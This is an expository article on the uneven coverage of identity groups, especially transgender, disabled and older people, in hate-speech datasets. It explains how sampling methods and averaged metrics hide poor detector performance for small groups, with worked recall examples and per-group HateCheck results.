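# Gaps in identity-group coverage in hate-speech datasets, and synthetic data as a way to fill them

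## How does a detector learn what hate speech is, and how can an average score hide a neglected group?

Hate speech detection means automatically identifying written posts that attack people for belonging to some group. Social media companies use it to choose which posts a moderator should read, and researchers use it to measure how much hate circulates. The programs that do this, called detectors, have mostly learned from datasets of posts that people labelled. Those datasets hold many attacks on Black people and on women, but few on transgender, disabled or older people. Researchers have tried to fill the gap with synthetic data, meaning examples that a program writes or alters. Whether that helps depends on what a detector learns from its examples, and on whether anyone would notice if it failed a small group.

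Hateful posts are rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages, based on 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 that trained native speakers labeled. A random sample would therefore contain almost no hate speech, so people who build datasets search for hateful posts, often with lists of slurs or a rough first detector.

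### Hate speech and offensive language

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for being part of that group. Its protected characteristics include age, disability, gender identity, race, religion, sex and sexual orientation, and broadly follow British, American and European equality law. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the United Nations definition, which is somewhat wider because it covers discriminatory language as well as attacks and leaves the list of characteristics open.

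Both definitions require a tie to a group, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) treats that tie as what separates hate speech from other abuse. Its example is the sentence "They should lock you up!", which is threatening but is not hate speech, even if the target belongs to a minority. Adding a slur for that minority makes it hate speech, because the slur connects the threat to the target's group membership.

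Offensive language is crude or insulting text without that tie. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) labels it separately because words that look hateful on a list are common in rap lyrics and among Black Americans who use a reclaimed slur. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers rechecked the 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test posts where a newer detector disagreed with the original label. They found 335 of the labels questionable, partly because the crowd workers had been inconsistent in separating offensive posts from hateful ones. That is about 17% of the test set, counting only the posts where the detector disagreed.

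Definitions of hate speech also vary between datasets. Khurana and colleagues point out that some don't specify the possible targets while others cover only racism and sexism, and that dataset builders have to decide whether abuse of a dominant group counts. The detector learns these choices from its training data. If a dataset's only labels are racist, sexist and normal, an attack on disabled people can only be labelled "normal".

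### From labelled posts to a working detector

Training usually starts from a language model that has learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. BERT and RoBERTa, from 2018 and 2019, were the standard choices for years. Developers add a small output layer that gives each post a score between 0 and 1, then train the model on labelled posts in batches. After each batch, an algorithm compares the scores with the human labels and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Developers hold back some posts to decide when to stop training and others for the final test. They pick a threshold, commonly 0.5, above which the detector flags a post.

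Röttger and colleagues trained two detectors this way, using 80% of the posts for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Only about 5 or 6% of the posts in their two training sets were hateful, so they gave errors on hateful posts extra weight. Without a correction like this, a detector can score well by calling nearly everything harmless. A detector can neglect small groups within the hateful posts for the same reason. Training lowers the average error, and a group that supplies 1% of the examples has roughly 1% of the weight in that average.

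With a general-purpose large language model, a developer can also describe hate speech in a prompt and ask whether a post fits, without any labelled examples. *xList-Hate* (2026) uses this "zero-shot" set-up as a baseline alongside ordinary training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an approach between the two, in which a model tuned for safety classification in general applies whatever written policy the developer supplies at the moment of use. If such models work equally well for everyone, gaps in training data matter less. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests that prompting with a few examples is especially useful for rare kinds of abuse, where training data is scarce.

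Task-specific training still seems to help a good deal. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, tuned a fairly small language model on 36 English datasets and compared it with a prompted GPT5-mini. Over 17 tasks, the tuned model averaged 70.3 and GPT5-mini 55.3, though GPT5-mini scored higher on three tasks. Some of the tuned model's lead probably comes from having learned each dataset's labelling habits, which a prompted model has no chance to do. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may have narrowed. But even a developer who relies entirely on prompting needs labelled posts about transgender people to find out whether the model works for them.

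### Targets, categories and subgroups

A post's target is the group it attacks, if it is hateful, or the group it is about, if it is harmless. A dataset can teach or test the difference between hateful and harmless talk about a group only if it contains both, so coverage means the number of labelled examples of both kinds that a dataset holds about a group. Some datasets do not record the targets of harmless posts. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, had to drop most of a corpus from the social network Gab because its annotators had named a target only where they saw hate.

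Identity categories are broad headings such as race, religion or gender, and subgroups are the specific groups under them. Transgender people are usually grouped under gender. Measuring Hate Speech, the largest of the four test collections described below, lists women, men, non-binary people, transgender women, transgender men and "transgender (unspecified)" under that heading. HateCheck keeps trans people separate from women, but when Sachdeva and colleagues used it to test a program that predicts targets, they merged the two into a single gender category to match their own labels. The program scored 0.954 out of 1 on the merged category, which doesn't show how well it did on trans people alone.

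HateXplain has no category for them at all. Its gender category includes only men and women, and according to a note in the paper, the researchers removed other gender and sexual-orientation groups because too few posts were about them. A table of categories would still show gender as covered in all three collections.

### Recall, precision and F1

Take a set of test posts with human labels. Call the hateful posts that the detector flags true positives (TP), the hateful posts it lets through false negatives (FN), and the harmless posts it flags false positives (FP). Then:

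- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hateful posts that the detector catches.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that really are hateful.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

The harmonic mean is close to the lower of its two parts, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. Hate F1 is the F1 for hateful posts. Many papers instead report macro-F1, which averages hate F1 with the F1 for harmless posts. Plain accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is nearly useless on real traffic because, at Tonneau and colleagues' rate of 0.29% hateful posts, a detector that never flags anything is 99.7% accurate.

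Suppose a test set has 1,000 hateful posts. Of these, 950 attack well-covered groups, and the detector catches 80% of them, or 760. The other 50 attack transgender people, and it catches 20%, or 10. Overall recall is 770 out of 1,000, or 77%. If the detector had also caught 80% of the attacks on transgender people, overall recall would be 80%, only three points higher. The difference is the group's share of the test set times its shortfall in recall, here 5% of 60 points. If the detector missed every attack on transgender people, overall recall would still be 76%.

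The group gap is the difference in recall between the groups a detector serves best and worst, here 60 points (80% versus 20%). Category scores can hide it too. Suppose 450 of the 950 well-covered posts attack women, so the gender category holds 500 posts, including the 50 that attack transgender people. The detector catches 360 of the 450 and 10 of the 50, for a gender recall of 74%, which is unlikely to cause concern. Developers could also recover the three points lost from overall recall without catching any more posts that attack transgender people, by raising recall for everyone else from 80% to a little over 83%.

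Real results also show wider gaps when categories are split into subgroups. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, and found a gap of 11.3 F1 points between its best and worst categories but 29.3 points between its best and worst subgroups.

Recall is also hard to measure for groups with few test posts. If a detector catches 10 of 50 hateful posts targeting a group, its true recall for that group could plausibly lie anywhere from about 11% to 33%. If it catches one of five, the range is about 4% to 62%, which is too wide to be informative. Thin coverage therefore makes it harder both to detect hate speech against a group and to recognize when a detector is failing to do so.

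### Two ways to fail a group

Recall measures only one kind of error, missed hate, which leaves a group's members exposed. A detector can also show identity-term bias, flagging harmless posts that mention the group, which silences the people most likely to write them. Suppose the detector in the invented example, which catches only a fifth of the hate against transgender people, also flags 190 harmless posts, 40 of them about transgender people. Its overall precision is 770 out of 960, or 80%, but only 10 of the 50 posts it flags about transgender people are hateful, a precision of 20%.

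Lowering the threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless text, so reducing one error increases the other. When Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial detectors around the turn of 2021, Google's Perspective got 89.5% of the hateful test cases right but only 48.2% of the harmless ones, while Two Hat's SiftNinja got 9.0% and 86.6%. Both systems are now dated, and Google's service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but newer tests show the same trade-off. On their random sample of tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which a trained detector had both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1, which they prompted without training, reached high recall only at very low precision. Lowering the threshold for all groups would be a poor remedy for missed attacks on one small group, since it would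 add false alarms for every group.

Mathew and colleagues measure the errors separately, using three scores that do not depend on a threshold. Each score is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen toxic post (hateful or offensive) above a randomly chosen normal one, but the posts are drawn from different sets. The first score uses normal posts that mention the group and toxic posts that do not, and a low value indicates identity-term bias. The second uses toxic posts that mention the group and normal posts that do not, and a low value means the detector underrates attacks on that group. The third uses only posts that mention the group.

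### The four test collections

Four collections recur in the research on neglected groups. They differ in who wrote the texts as much as in size.

| Collection | Texts | Origin | Labellers | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 50,070 comments | YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, 2019 | 11,143 US crowd workers | 8 categories, 42 subgroups |
| HateXplain | 20,148 posts | Twitter and Gab | Three crowd workers per post | Ten groups with at least 100 posts each |
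| HateCheck | 3,728 short cases | Researchers, mostly from templates | Five trained annotators per case | Seven |
| HateBenchSet | 7,838 texts | Six language models | Three of the paper's authors | 34 |

**Measuring Hate Speech** treats hatefulness as a matter of degree. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, asked annotators ten questions about each comment, on matters such as insult, dehumanisation and support for violence, and combined the answers into one score with a statistical model borrowed from psychological testing:

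log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that an annotator picks answer k over the next milder answer. On the right, θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the question (a question about genocide is difficult because few comments support it), α is the annotator's threshold for seeing hate, and τ_k is the rarity of answer k. Fitting the model to all the answers at once separates how hateful a comment is from how readily an annotator sees hate. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, which accompanies a public release of 39,565 comments, gives the rule of thumb that a score above 0.5 is roughly hate speech.

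Annotators also had to say whether each comment was "directed at or about" any group, so supportive comments have target labels too. That makes the corpus unusually useful for studying neglected groups, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses it to test language models as raters. Many other researchers want a simple yes-or-no label. Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, averaged the annotators' answers to the direct hate-speech question, which gave 35,243 posts, 9,046 of them hateful. That share, about a quarter, is far above the rate on any real platform because Kennedy and colleagues deliberately oversampled hateful comments. The annotators were also a narrow group, 99% of them cisgender according to Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*.

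HateXplain labels each post by majority vote among three workers. Mathew and colleagues gathered the posts by searching for listed words. Workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified their choice. The researchers set aside 919 posts that received three different labels. About 88% of the hateful posts come from Gab, so a detector trained on the dataset may partly learn to recognise the platform.

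**HateCheck** is a set of 29 functional tests, each a batch of short cases written to check one ability. Röttger and colleagues built the tests from earlier research and interviews with 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful cases and eleven contain harmless lookalikes, such as denials of hate or quotations of it by people who object. Templates put women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants into the same sentences. Each group therefore gets 421 templated cases, so a large group cannot outweigh a small one. The sentences average under nine words and are cleaner than typical online posts. Röttger and colleagues caution that failing a test reveals a weakness in a detector, but passing is only weak evidence that the detector works well.

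**HateBenchSet** is the only one of the four that language models wrote. Shen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four open models, all since superseded, produce the same number of texts about each group. Two of the researchers labelled each text, and a third settled disagreements. They discarded the 3,178 of 11,016 outputs in which the model had declined to answer. The remaining texts include an average of about 107 hateful ones per group, so a measured recall of 80% for any one group could be off by seven or eight points by chance.

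## Which groups do hate-speech datasets cover, and why those?

The four test collections are a small part of what researchers have built. The widest count is in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, a systematic review by Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024). They searched three academic databases for papers that introduced a new dataset of hateful communication, including cyberbullying and offensive language as well as hate speech. Of 2,533 matches, they kept 341 papers, which introduced 492 datasets. The search ran up to March 2022 and included only papers written in English, though the datasets span 49 languages.

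Three reviewers read the papers and recorded every group that the researchers mentioned in their definition of hate or took steps to include.

| Target | Datasets | Share of all 492 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 188 | 38% |
| Gender | 172 | 35% |
| Religion | 158 | 32% |
| Sexuality | 110 | 22% |
| Other (such as celebrities or students) | 103 | 21% |
| Political affiliation | 92 | 19% |
| No specific target | 178 | 36% |

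Of the 314 datasets with a specific target, 60% cover race, 55% gender and 50% religion, and a dataset can count in more than one category. Age, disability, social class, body image and membership of an organisation are all rare.

These are shares of datasets, so they are only a loose guide to coverage. A dataset counts towards gender whether it was built to cover attacks on women, transgender people or both, and a collection of 500 posts counts as much as one of 100,000. Yu and colleagues say they did not look at finer groups within the categories. They found that since 2017 researchers have covered a greater variety of groups than in the five years before, and more groups per dataset.

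A table in Khurana and colleagues' paper shows which groups are included in the definitions of 18 English datasets whose builders specified their targets. Seventeen of the 18 definitions include race, ethnicity or origin in some form, and 16 include gender or women. Eleven include disability or health, and two include age. Three mention gender identity and one lists LGBT+ people, but the only one that names trans people specifically is HateCheck, a test suite that is too small and artificial to train on. Disability, at least, is therefore included in more definitions than the field-wide count would suggest. But adding a group to a definition is easy, and it doesn't add any posts about that group to the dataset.

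### What researchers define and what they collect

Suppose a team defines hate speech as attacks on people for their race, gender or religion. Yu and colleagues call these the conceptualised targets. The team then searches for sexist terms and asks labellers to mark attacks on women. This makes gender the only operationalised target, meaning one the team built into its collection or labelling. If some of the collected posts attack people for their politics, politics is a detected target, meaning one that is present in the data regardless of what the team planned or reported.

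Yu and colleagues took 15 widely cited English datasets, chosen partly because they were easy to obtain, and compared the targets each team defined (conceptualised) with those it labelled (operationalised). The two matched in only three datasets. Seven teams defined targets but didn't label which one each post attacked. Two labelled more targets than they had defined. One of these set out to study hostility to immigrants, found a lot of talk about politicians in its data, and added a label for them. The remaining three teams were studying general abuse or toxicity and specified no targets.

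Fifteen datasets are too few to put much weight on the exact proportion. The more useful finding is that targets tended to appear in the posts when researchers had both defined and labelled them, whereas targets they had only defined were often scarce or missing. Yu and colleagues suspect that having to label a target keeps researchers thinking about it throughout the work. This seems plausible, although teams that care more about a group would probably define and label it anyway.

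Most of the 15 datasets had no target labels, so Yu and colleagues identified targets by searching each hateful post for keywords. They started from 51 terms that earlier researchers had picked out of Hatebase, a crowd-built dictionary of slurs, added more, and sorted the full list into 11 categories. Pooled over the 15 datasets, 22% of hateful posts matched gender, 9% race, 9% disability, 8% sexuality, 7% politics, 4% religion, 2% age and 1% class, while about 35% matched no category.

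Those percentages are rough. The reviewers checked 33 matched posts by hand, three per category, and found that the method had identified the right target in 21. They report a precision of 68%, but 21 out of 33 is 64%, and with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 78%. The method did worst on age and body image. The reviewers did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many attacks the list missed.

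Some of the errors come from the word list. The age category includes "kids", "Karen" and "Hitler". The disability category includes the r-word, which people often use against anyone they think is being stupid, and a blend of it with "liberal" used to insult left-wingers. So the 9% for disability is probably much higher than the share of posts that attack disabled people. Terms for transgender people are mostly in the gender category, so attacks on them are counted in the total for women. That category includes "trans" but not "transgender", so a post that used only the longer word would not be counted under gender.

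### Inside the categories

HateXplain has proper target labels, and they show a much steeper imbalance than any table of categories. Zhang and colleagues calculated that its three most frequent groups hold 44.4% of the labelled cases and its ten least frequent groups hold 2.7%. These groups average about 15% and 0.27% each, a ratio of roughly 55 to one. If every post carried one label, each of the ten least frequent groups would average about 54 of HateXplain's 20,148 posts, with about five in the standard test set, which holds a tenth of the data.

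Mathew and colleagues rank Black people, Muslims and Jews as the three groups that come up most in HateXplain's hateful posts, but don't give a count for each group. In offensive posts, the top three are women, Black people and gay people. Women are among the best-covered groups in the dataset overall, but the examples of them used to train a detector come disproportionately from posts labelled offensive but not hateful.

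HateXplain has no label for transgender, disabled or older people. Yet one of the most common insults in the dataset, the r-word, comes from intellectual disability. Mathew and colleagues list the words that workers most often highlighted as the reason for calling a post offensive, and the top three are the r-word, a sexist insult and "white". Together they appear in 47% of the 5,480 offensive posts, or about 2,600. Without a label for disability, the dataset's labels can't be used to measure how a detector treats disabled people.

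Measuring Hate Speech is broader. Its public release has seven identity categories. Casula and Tonelli found that race and gender are the largest, while age, disability and religion are less well covered. They assigned a category to a comment when a majority of its annotators had chosen it, which left only 48 comments in the corpus without one. Black people are counted under race, and women and transgender people are both counted under gender. The seven-way breakdown doesn't give separate counts for these groups, but a researcher can get them from the subgroup labels in the original annotations.

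### Emphasis differs by language

The ranking by category largely reflects English datasets, which make up 61% of Yu and colleagues' total. Race is the most frequent target in English, German, Portuguese and Italian datasets. Gender comes first in Spanish, French and mixed Hindi-English datasets. Religion comes first in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian, and is one of the main targets in Bengali and Urdu, with hatred of Muslims a major theme. Class, disability and age are rare targets in all these languages.

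Yu and colleagues think these differences partly reflect local politics and culture, and warn that they matter when developers merge datasets across languages. A developer who adds translated Arabic posts to a French training set gets more examples of religious hatred but few of other kinds. Merging also adds little for groups such as disabled people, who are poorly covered in every language.

### Counts made since 2022

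Reviews published after Yu and colleagues' cut-off have focused more on how researchers build datasets than on which groups those datasets cover. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 datasets in 36 languages, with searches up to February 2025. English was still by far the most common language, followed by Italian and German, and English's share had stayed stable over the years. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) had found that the English share was shrinking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two reviews may disagree because they differed in search scope and method.

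A 2025 survey by Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues covers 28 English hate-speech datasets published from 2016 to 2023. Nine of them focus on one or two kinds of hatred. Of these nine, eight cover misogyny or sexism, three cover racism and one covers Islamophobia. None of the 28 is devoted to hatred of transgender, disabled or older people. The survey was more likely to find datasets on racism and sexism, however, because its search terms included those two words but no equivalent word for hatred of other groups. Wang and colleagues left both words out of their search for this reason.

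Some datasets do cover neglected groups. The 2019 Kaggle competition on bias in toxicity detection released about 1.8 million comments with identity labels that include transgender people and three kinds of disability. The dataset's main label is toxicity, which is broader than hate speech, and the identity labels describe who a comment mentions. Researchers have also built some datasets specifically for neglected groups. But the datasets that most papers use for training and comparison still cover groups unevenly, and Zhang and colleagues criticize both HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech for this.

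### Rarity makes random collection unaffordable

The simplest way to build a fair dataset would be to label random posts until every group had enough examples. Suppose 1 post in 200 is hateful and 1 hateful post in 50 attacks transgender people (invented numbers, but not extreme ones). Then 1 post in 10,000 is a hateful post attacking transgender people, and finding 1,000 of them means labelling about 10 million posts.

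Labelling 10 million posts is far out of reach. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) spent about $5,000 to have three crowd workers label each of 9,667 tweets for *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, or roughly 52 cents a tweet. At that rate, 10 million posts would cost about $5.2 million. The job would also be 18 times the size of the largest manual labelling effort in hate-speech research so far, the 2026 audit of 540,000 tweets by Tonneau and colleagues. At the 0.29% rate that the audit found, rather than 1 in 200, the collector would need about 17 million posts.

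The rarity of hate speech makes examples hard to collect for every group, but harder for some than for others. If 1 hateful post in 5 attacked women, collecting the same 1,000 examples would take 1 million posts. That is still too many for most academic budgets, so nearly all researchers look for faster ways to find hateful posts, and these shortcuts cause most of the distortion in the datasets.

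### Search methods return the groups people already had in mind

The most common shortcut for finding posts is to search for a list of words. Wang and colleagues found that researchers had used keywords or hashtags to choose posts for 73 of the 135 datasets in their review. In Yu and colleagues' review, only 170 of the 492 datasets came with a description of how researchers had collected the posts. Of these, 52 relied on a word list and 57 on sampling that was at least partly random.

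Rahman and colleagues describe searching for hate speech with a word list in terms of overlapping sets. The search finds both hateful and harmless posts that contain a listed word, and labellers weed out the harmless ones. It misses hateful posts that contain no listed word, so labellers never see them. These missed posts are the problem, because the finished dataset doesn't show how many there were or whom they attacked.

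The lists almost certainly miss a larger fraction of attacks on some groups than on others, which distorts the groups' proportions in the dataset. Suppose a platform has 10,000 attacks on Black people and 1,000 on transgender people. A slur list matches 60% of the attacks on Black people, because its compilers knew that vocabulary well, but only 20% of the attacks on transgender people, which more often use ordinary words. The search returns 6,000 attacks on Black people and 200 on transgender people, so a ratio of ten to one on the platform becomes thirty to one in the dataset.

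The 60% and 20% are made up, but there is good evidence that the vocabulary of hate depends on the target. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) compared the words that are unusually common in attacks on each group. "Terrorist" and "bomb" stood out in attacks on Muslims and Arabs, "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) in attacks on Black people, and words related to bathrooms in attacks on LGBTQ+ people. "Bathroom" is useless as a search term on its own, since nearly every post that contains it is harmless. A list of search terms that works for one group will therefore miss attacks on others, and attacks on some groups are hard to find by keyword because the attackers favour everyday words.

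HateXplain may show the same effect. Mathew and colleagues gathered its posts with a combined word list from three earlier projects. The words that labellers highlighted most often in hateful posts were slurs for Black people and Jews, and an old spelling of "Muslims". These words appeared in 30% of the hateful posts and refer to the three groups at the top of HateXplain's ranking. The dataset alone can't show whether these groups really were the most attacked or the lists were best at finding attacks on them.

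Rahman and colleagues tried to measure how much lists miss. Their "relative coverage" divides the number of hateful posts without a known hate word by the number with one:

relative coverage = 100 × (all hateful posts − hateful posts with a listed word) / hateful posts with a listed word

Four older datasets necessarily score zero because they were built from word lists. A fifth, which mixed keyword search with random sampling, scores 10.4%. Rahman and colleagues' own dataset scores 14.6%, which means that about one hateful tweet in eight contained no listed word. I expect the true share to be higher, so the lists are probably less complete than this result suggests.

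The dataset was collected by pooling, in which models trained on five earlier datasets scored a large random sample of tweets and people labelled those that scored above a threshold. The earlier datasets included one on racism and sexism and one on hate against women and immigrants. Pooling doesn't require a word list, but it still favours posts that resemble the hate speech in earlier datasets.

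Another shortcut is to collect posts from places or people likely to produce hate speech. Wang and colleagues counted 26 datasets built from posts sent to particular pages or accounts, and 25 built from the output of particular users. This can let a few accounts dominate a dataset. The 2016 corpus of racist and sexist tweets by Zeerak Talat and Dirk Hovy, often cited as Waseem and Hovy, is one of the most widely used hate-speech datasets. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) found that one account had written 1,927 of its tweets labelled racist, and that two others had written 1,320 and 964 of those labelled sexist. Rahman and colleagues cite a figure of 96% for the first account's share of the racist tweets, so the corpus's examples of racism mostly reflect whom one person chose to attack.

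### Competitions, funding and the pull of English

The organisers of shared tasks, competitions in which every team trains and tests on the same data, also often decide which kinds of hatred datasets cover. Ten of the 28 datasets in Bäumler and colleagues' survey came from shared tasks. EVALITA in 2018 was about misogyny, HatEval in 2019 about hatred of women and immigrants, and EXIST in 2023 about sexism. A shared task produces a clean, documented dataset and published scores to beat, so people keep using the dataset long after the competition ends. Groups without their own shared task miss out on these resources.

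Researchers at American institutions contributed to 27% of the datasets that Yu and colleagues counted, followed by those in India and the United Kingdom at 12% each. Much of the output is in English, even from countries where it is not an official language. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because labelling is expensive, good tools for processing English already exist, and English datasets attract more users. *From Languages to Geographies* compared the home countries of Twitter users whose posts appear in hate-speech datasets with those of Twitter users in general, Facebook and Instagram users, and all speakers of the language. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the findings, users from the United States and the United Kingdom remain over-represented.

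The groups that get attacked vary by country, which affects coverage. The clearest example is caste, which is a basis for hatred in India. India has a very large number of English-speaking users, yet only one of the 18 definitions in Khurana and colleagues' table includes caste.

### Yes-or-no labels hide the gap, and reuse spreads it

Most work on hate-speech detection treats the task as a yes-or-no question. Of Wang and colleagues' 135 datasets, 34 have only a binary label, and 43 of the 54 with a hierarchy of labels start from a binary one. Yu and colleagues see a trade-off between effort and benefit, since recording the target takes extra time for every post and competitions usually score only whether a model detects the hate.

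Omitting target labels makes later work harder. One of the most popular datasets, Davidson and colleagues' 2017 collection of about 25,000 tweets, has none. Anyone who wants to know how many of its hateful tweets attack disabled people has to relabel it or use a keyword search, which is prone to the same errors as Yu and colleagues' word list. Without target labels, developers can't count the posts about each group, so they don't notice shortages and can't give a group's posts extra weight.

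Even where target labels exist, small groups tend to drop out during processing. Mathew and colleagues recorded a target only when two of the three workers had chosen it, and then kept only communities with at least 100 posts. Both rules are sensible ways to get reliable statistics, but they remove the groups with the fewest posts from the results, including any whose members labellers tend to put under different headings.

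Later projects then inherit the gaps. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023), which aimed to identify the targets of hate on the social network Parler, used HateXplain among its sources. It kept what it lists as the four largest groups (Muslims, Jews, Black people and LGBT people) and labelled everyone else "Other". Disabled people, who had no label in HateXplain, could not get one in the Parler dataset either. Of Wang and colleagues' 135 datasets, 71 also borrowed their definitions from earlier work.

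Availability narrows the choice further. About half of the 492 datasets in Yu and colleagues' review were nominally public, but some links were expired or wrong, and they could obtain 230. A researcher who needs a dataset quickly will pick one that is easy to download and that other papers have already reported scores on, usually one of the older English ones.

### Does the imbalance simply follow the attacks?

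Some groups get attacked more than others, and a dataset can reasonably reflect this. Checking whether existing datasets do requires a sample that nobody selected by keyword. The best one available is *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which contains 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, all from 21 September 2022. Three annotators labelled each tweet and wrote down the target of any hateful one in their own words.

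The gaps in coverage partly reflect how often each group is targeted. Race and gender were among the most common targets in the random tweets, as they are in the datasets. Age, disability, caste, occupation and social class were rare enough to be merged into "Other". Even unbiased collection of hate speech would therefore yield few posts about disabled or older people.

It is also partly wrong, most obviously about politics. Political hatred was one of the most common kinds in the random sample, and in German it made up 66% of all hate. Only 19% of the datasets in Yu and colleagues' review include political affiliation as a target, and race is the most frequent target in the German ones. Definitions explain some of this gap, since HateDay counts attacks on party supporters as hate speech, while many others, including HateCheck, do not protect political opinion. The differences in religion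 are harder to attribute to definitions. Religion accounted for 41% of hate in the Indian sample, mostly directed at Muslims, and for none in the Kenyan one, so no single English dataset could match both. According to Tonneau and colleagues, detectors do badly on real tweets partly because academic datasets emphasise different groups from those that people actually attack.

Mathew and colleagues note that HateXplain's top groups agree with the results of *Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media* (Silva, Mondal and colleagues, 2016), which sorted hateful posts by target. This seems to support the datasets' ranking, but it may tell us little about other targets, because both projects started from prominent words. Silva and colleagues categorised only the most common target words and said that their method was not designed to capture most hate speech.

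The random data can't settle the matter for transgender people. At HateDay's average rate of 0.7%, a sample of 20,000 tweets contains about 140 hateful ones. If 2% of those attacked transgender people, that would be about three tweets, so finding none wouldn't rule out a share that high. The Kenyan sample, at 0.2%, would have only about 40 hateful tweets across all groups. One day is also a short window, because attacks on a group can surge with a court case or an election.

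A group's share of all attacks is also a poor measure of how much its members suffer from them. Suppose that transgender people are 1% of users and receive 2% of the attacks, while women are 50% of users and receive 20%. A dataset that matched these shares of attacks would contain ten times as many attacks on women as on transgender people, even though transgender users receive five times as many attacks per person.

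Proportional sampling also collects too few hateful posts aimed at a small group to test a detector on. To measure a recall of around 80% to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 250 such posts, whatever the group's size. At the invented rates above, finding that many by random sampling would mean going through 2.5 million posts for transgender people and 250,000 for women.

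## How well do detectors serve transgender people and other thinly covered groups?

Random samples contain too few attacks on small groups to test a detector, so most of the evidence comes from texts that researchers wrote or generated in equal numbers for every group. On these tests, detectors from around 2020 performed badly for some groups, but those groups differed between detectors and were not always the thinly covered ones. Newer systems still miss more hate against some groups than others, and several flag harmless posts because of the group mentioned. Few studies report a separate score for transgender people, so conclusions about how well detectors serve them are partly inference.

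### HateCheck's results by group

HateCheck puts the names of seven groups into the same sentences, so any difference in a detector's scores between groups comes from how it handles their names. Röttger and colleagues tested four detectors, none of them current. Two were the BERT models they had trained, one on the Davidson tweets and one on about 100,000 tweets that Antigoni-Maria Founta's team had labelled. The other two were Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of each group's 421 cases that each detector got right.

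| Group | BERT (Davidson tweets) | BERT (Founta tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

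Both BERT models scored within five points of their best group on cases about trans people. The Davidson model did worst on women, even though they are among the best-covered groups in the field. It got 65% of the cases about women wrong, about twice its error rate for any other group. The Founta model did worst on disabled people, but the Davidson model did about as well on them as on most groups. The two models share an architecture, so their results probably differ because they were trained on different tweets.

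These figures mix hateful and harmless cases, which limits what they can show. About 69% of HateCheck cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would score about 69%, roughly what the two BERT models scored on trans people. A small gap between groups can also mislead. SiftNinja's was under five points, but only because it did badly for every group, missing 91% of the hateful cases.

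The detector that Casula and Tonelli started from in 2024, before they added any synthetic examples, did worse than the two with middling scores. It scored 0.10 out of 1 on HateCheck's cases about transgender people, its lowest score for any group.

### Other languages

A single detector can do worst on different groups in different languages. In *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) wrote similar tests in ten languages and ran them on a model they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. The French, Italian and Mandarin tests cover the same seven groups, so their scores can be compared. In French the model did worst on gay people, with a macro-F1 of 56.4 against 70.9 for women. In Italian it did worst on disabled people (64.4) and in Mandarin on Black people (66.7). Its scores for trans people were 65.4 in French, 67.6 in Italian and 71.0 in Mandarin,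 between two and six points below its scores for women. The training data contained no French or Mandarin hate speech, but the model's scores were also uneven in Italian.

Developers can also translate posts into English and run an English detector on the result. Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024), in *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, tested this on hate against LGBTQIA+ people, using GPT-3.5 both to translate and to classify. On the original posts, hate F1 was 0.80 in English, 0.75 in Chinese, 0.60 in Italian and 0.36 in posts that mix English and Tamil. Translating the posts into English lowered F1 to 0.68 for Chinese, 0.54 for Italian and 0.32 for English-Tamil. Recall on the English-Tamil posts fell from 50% to 29%.

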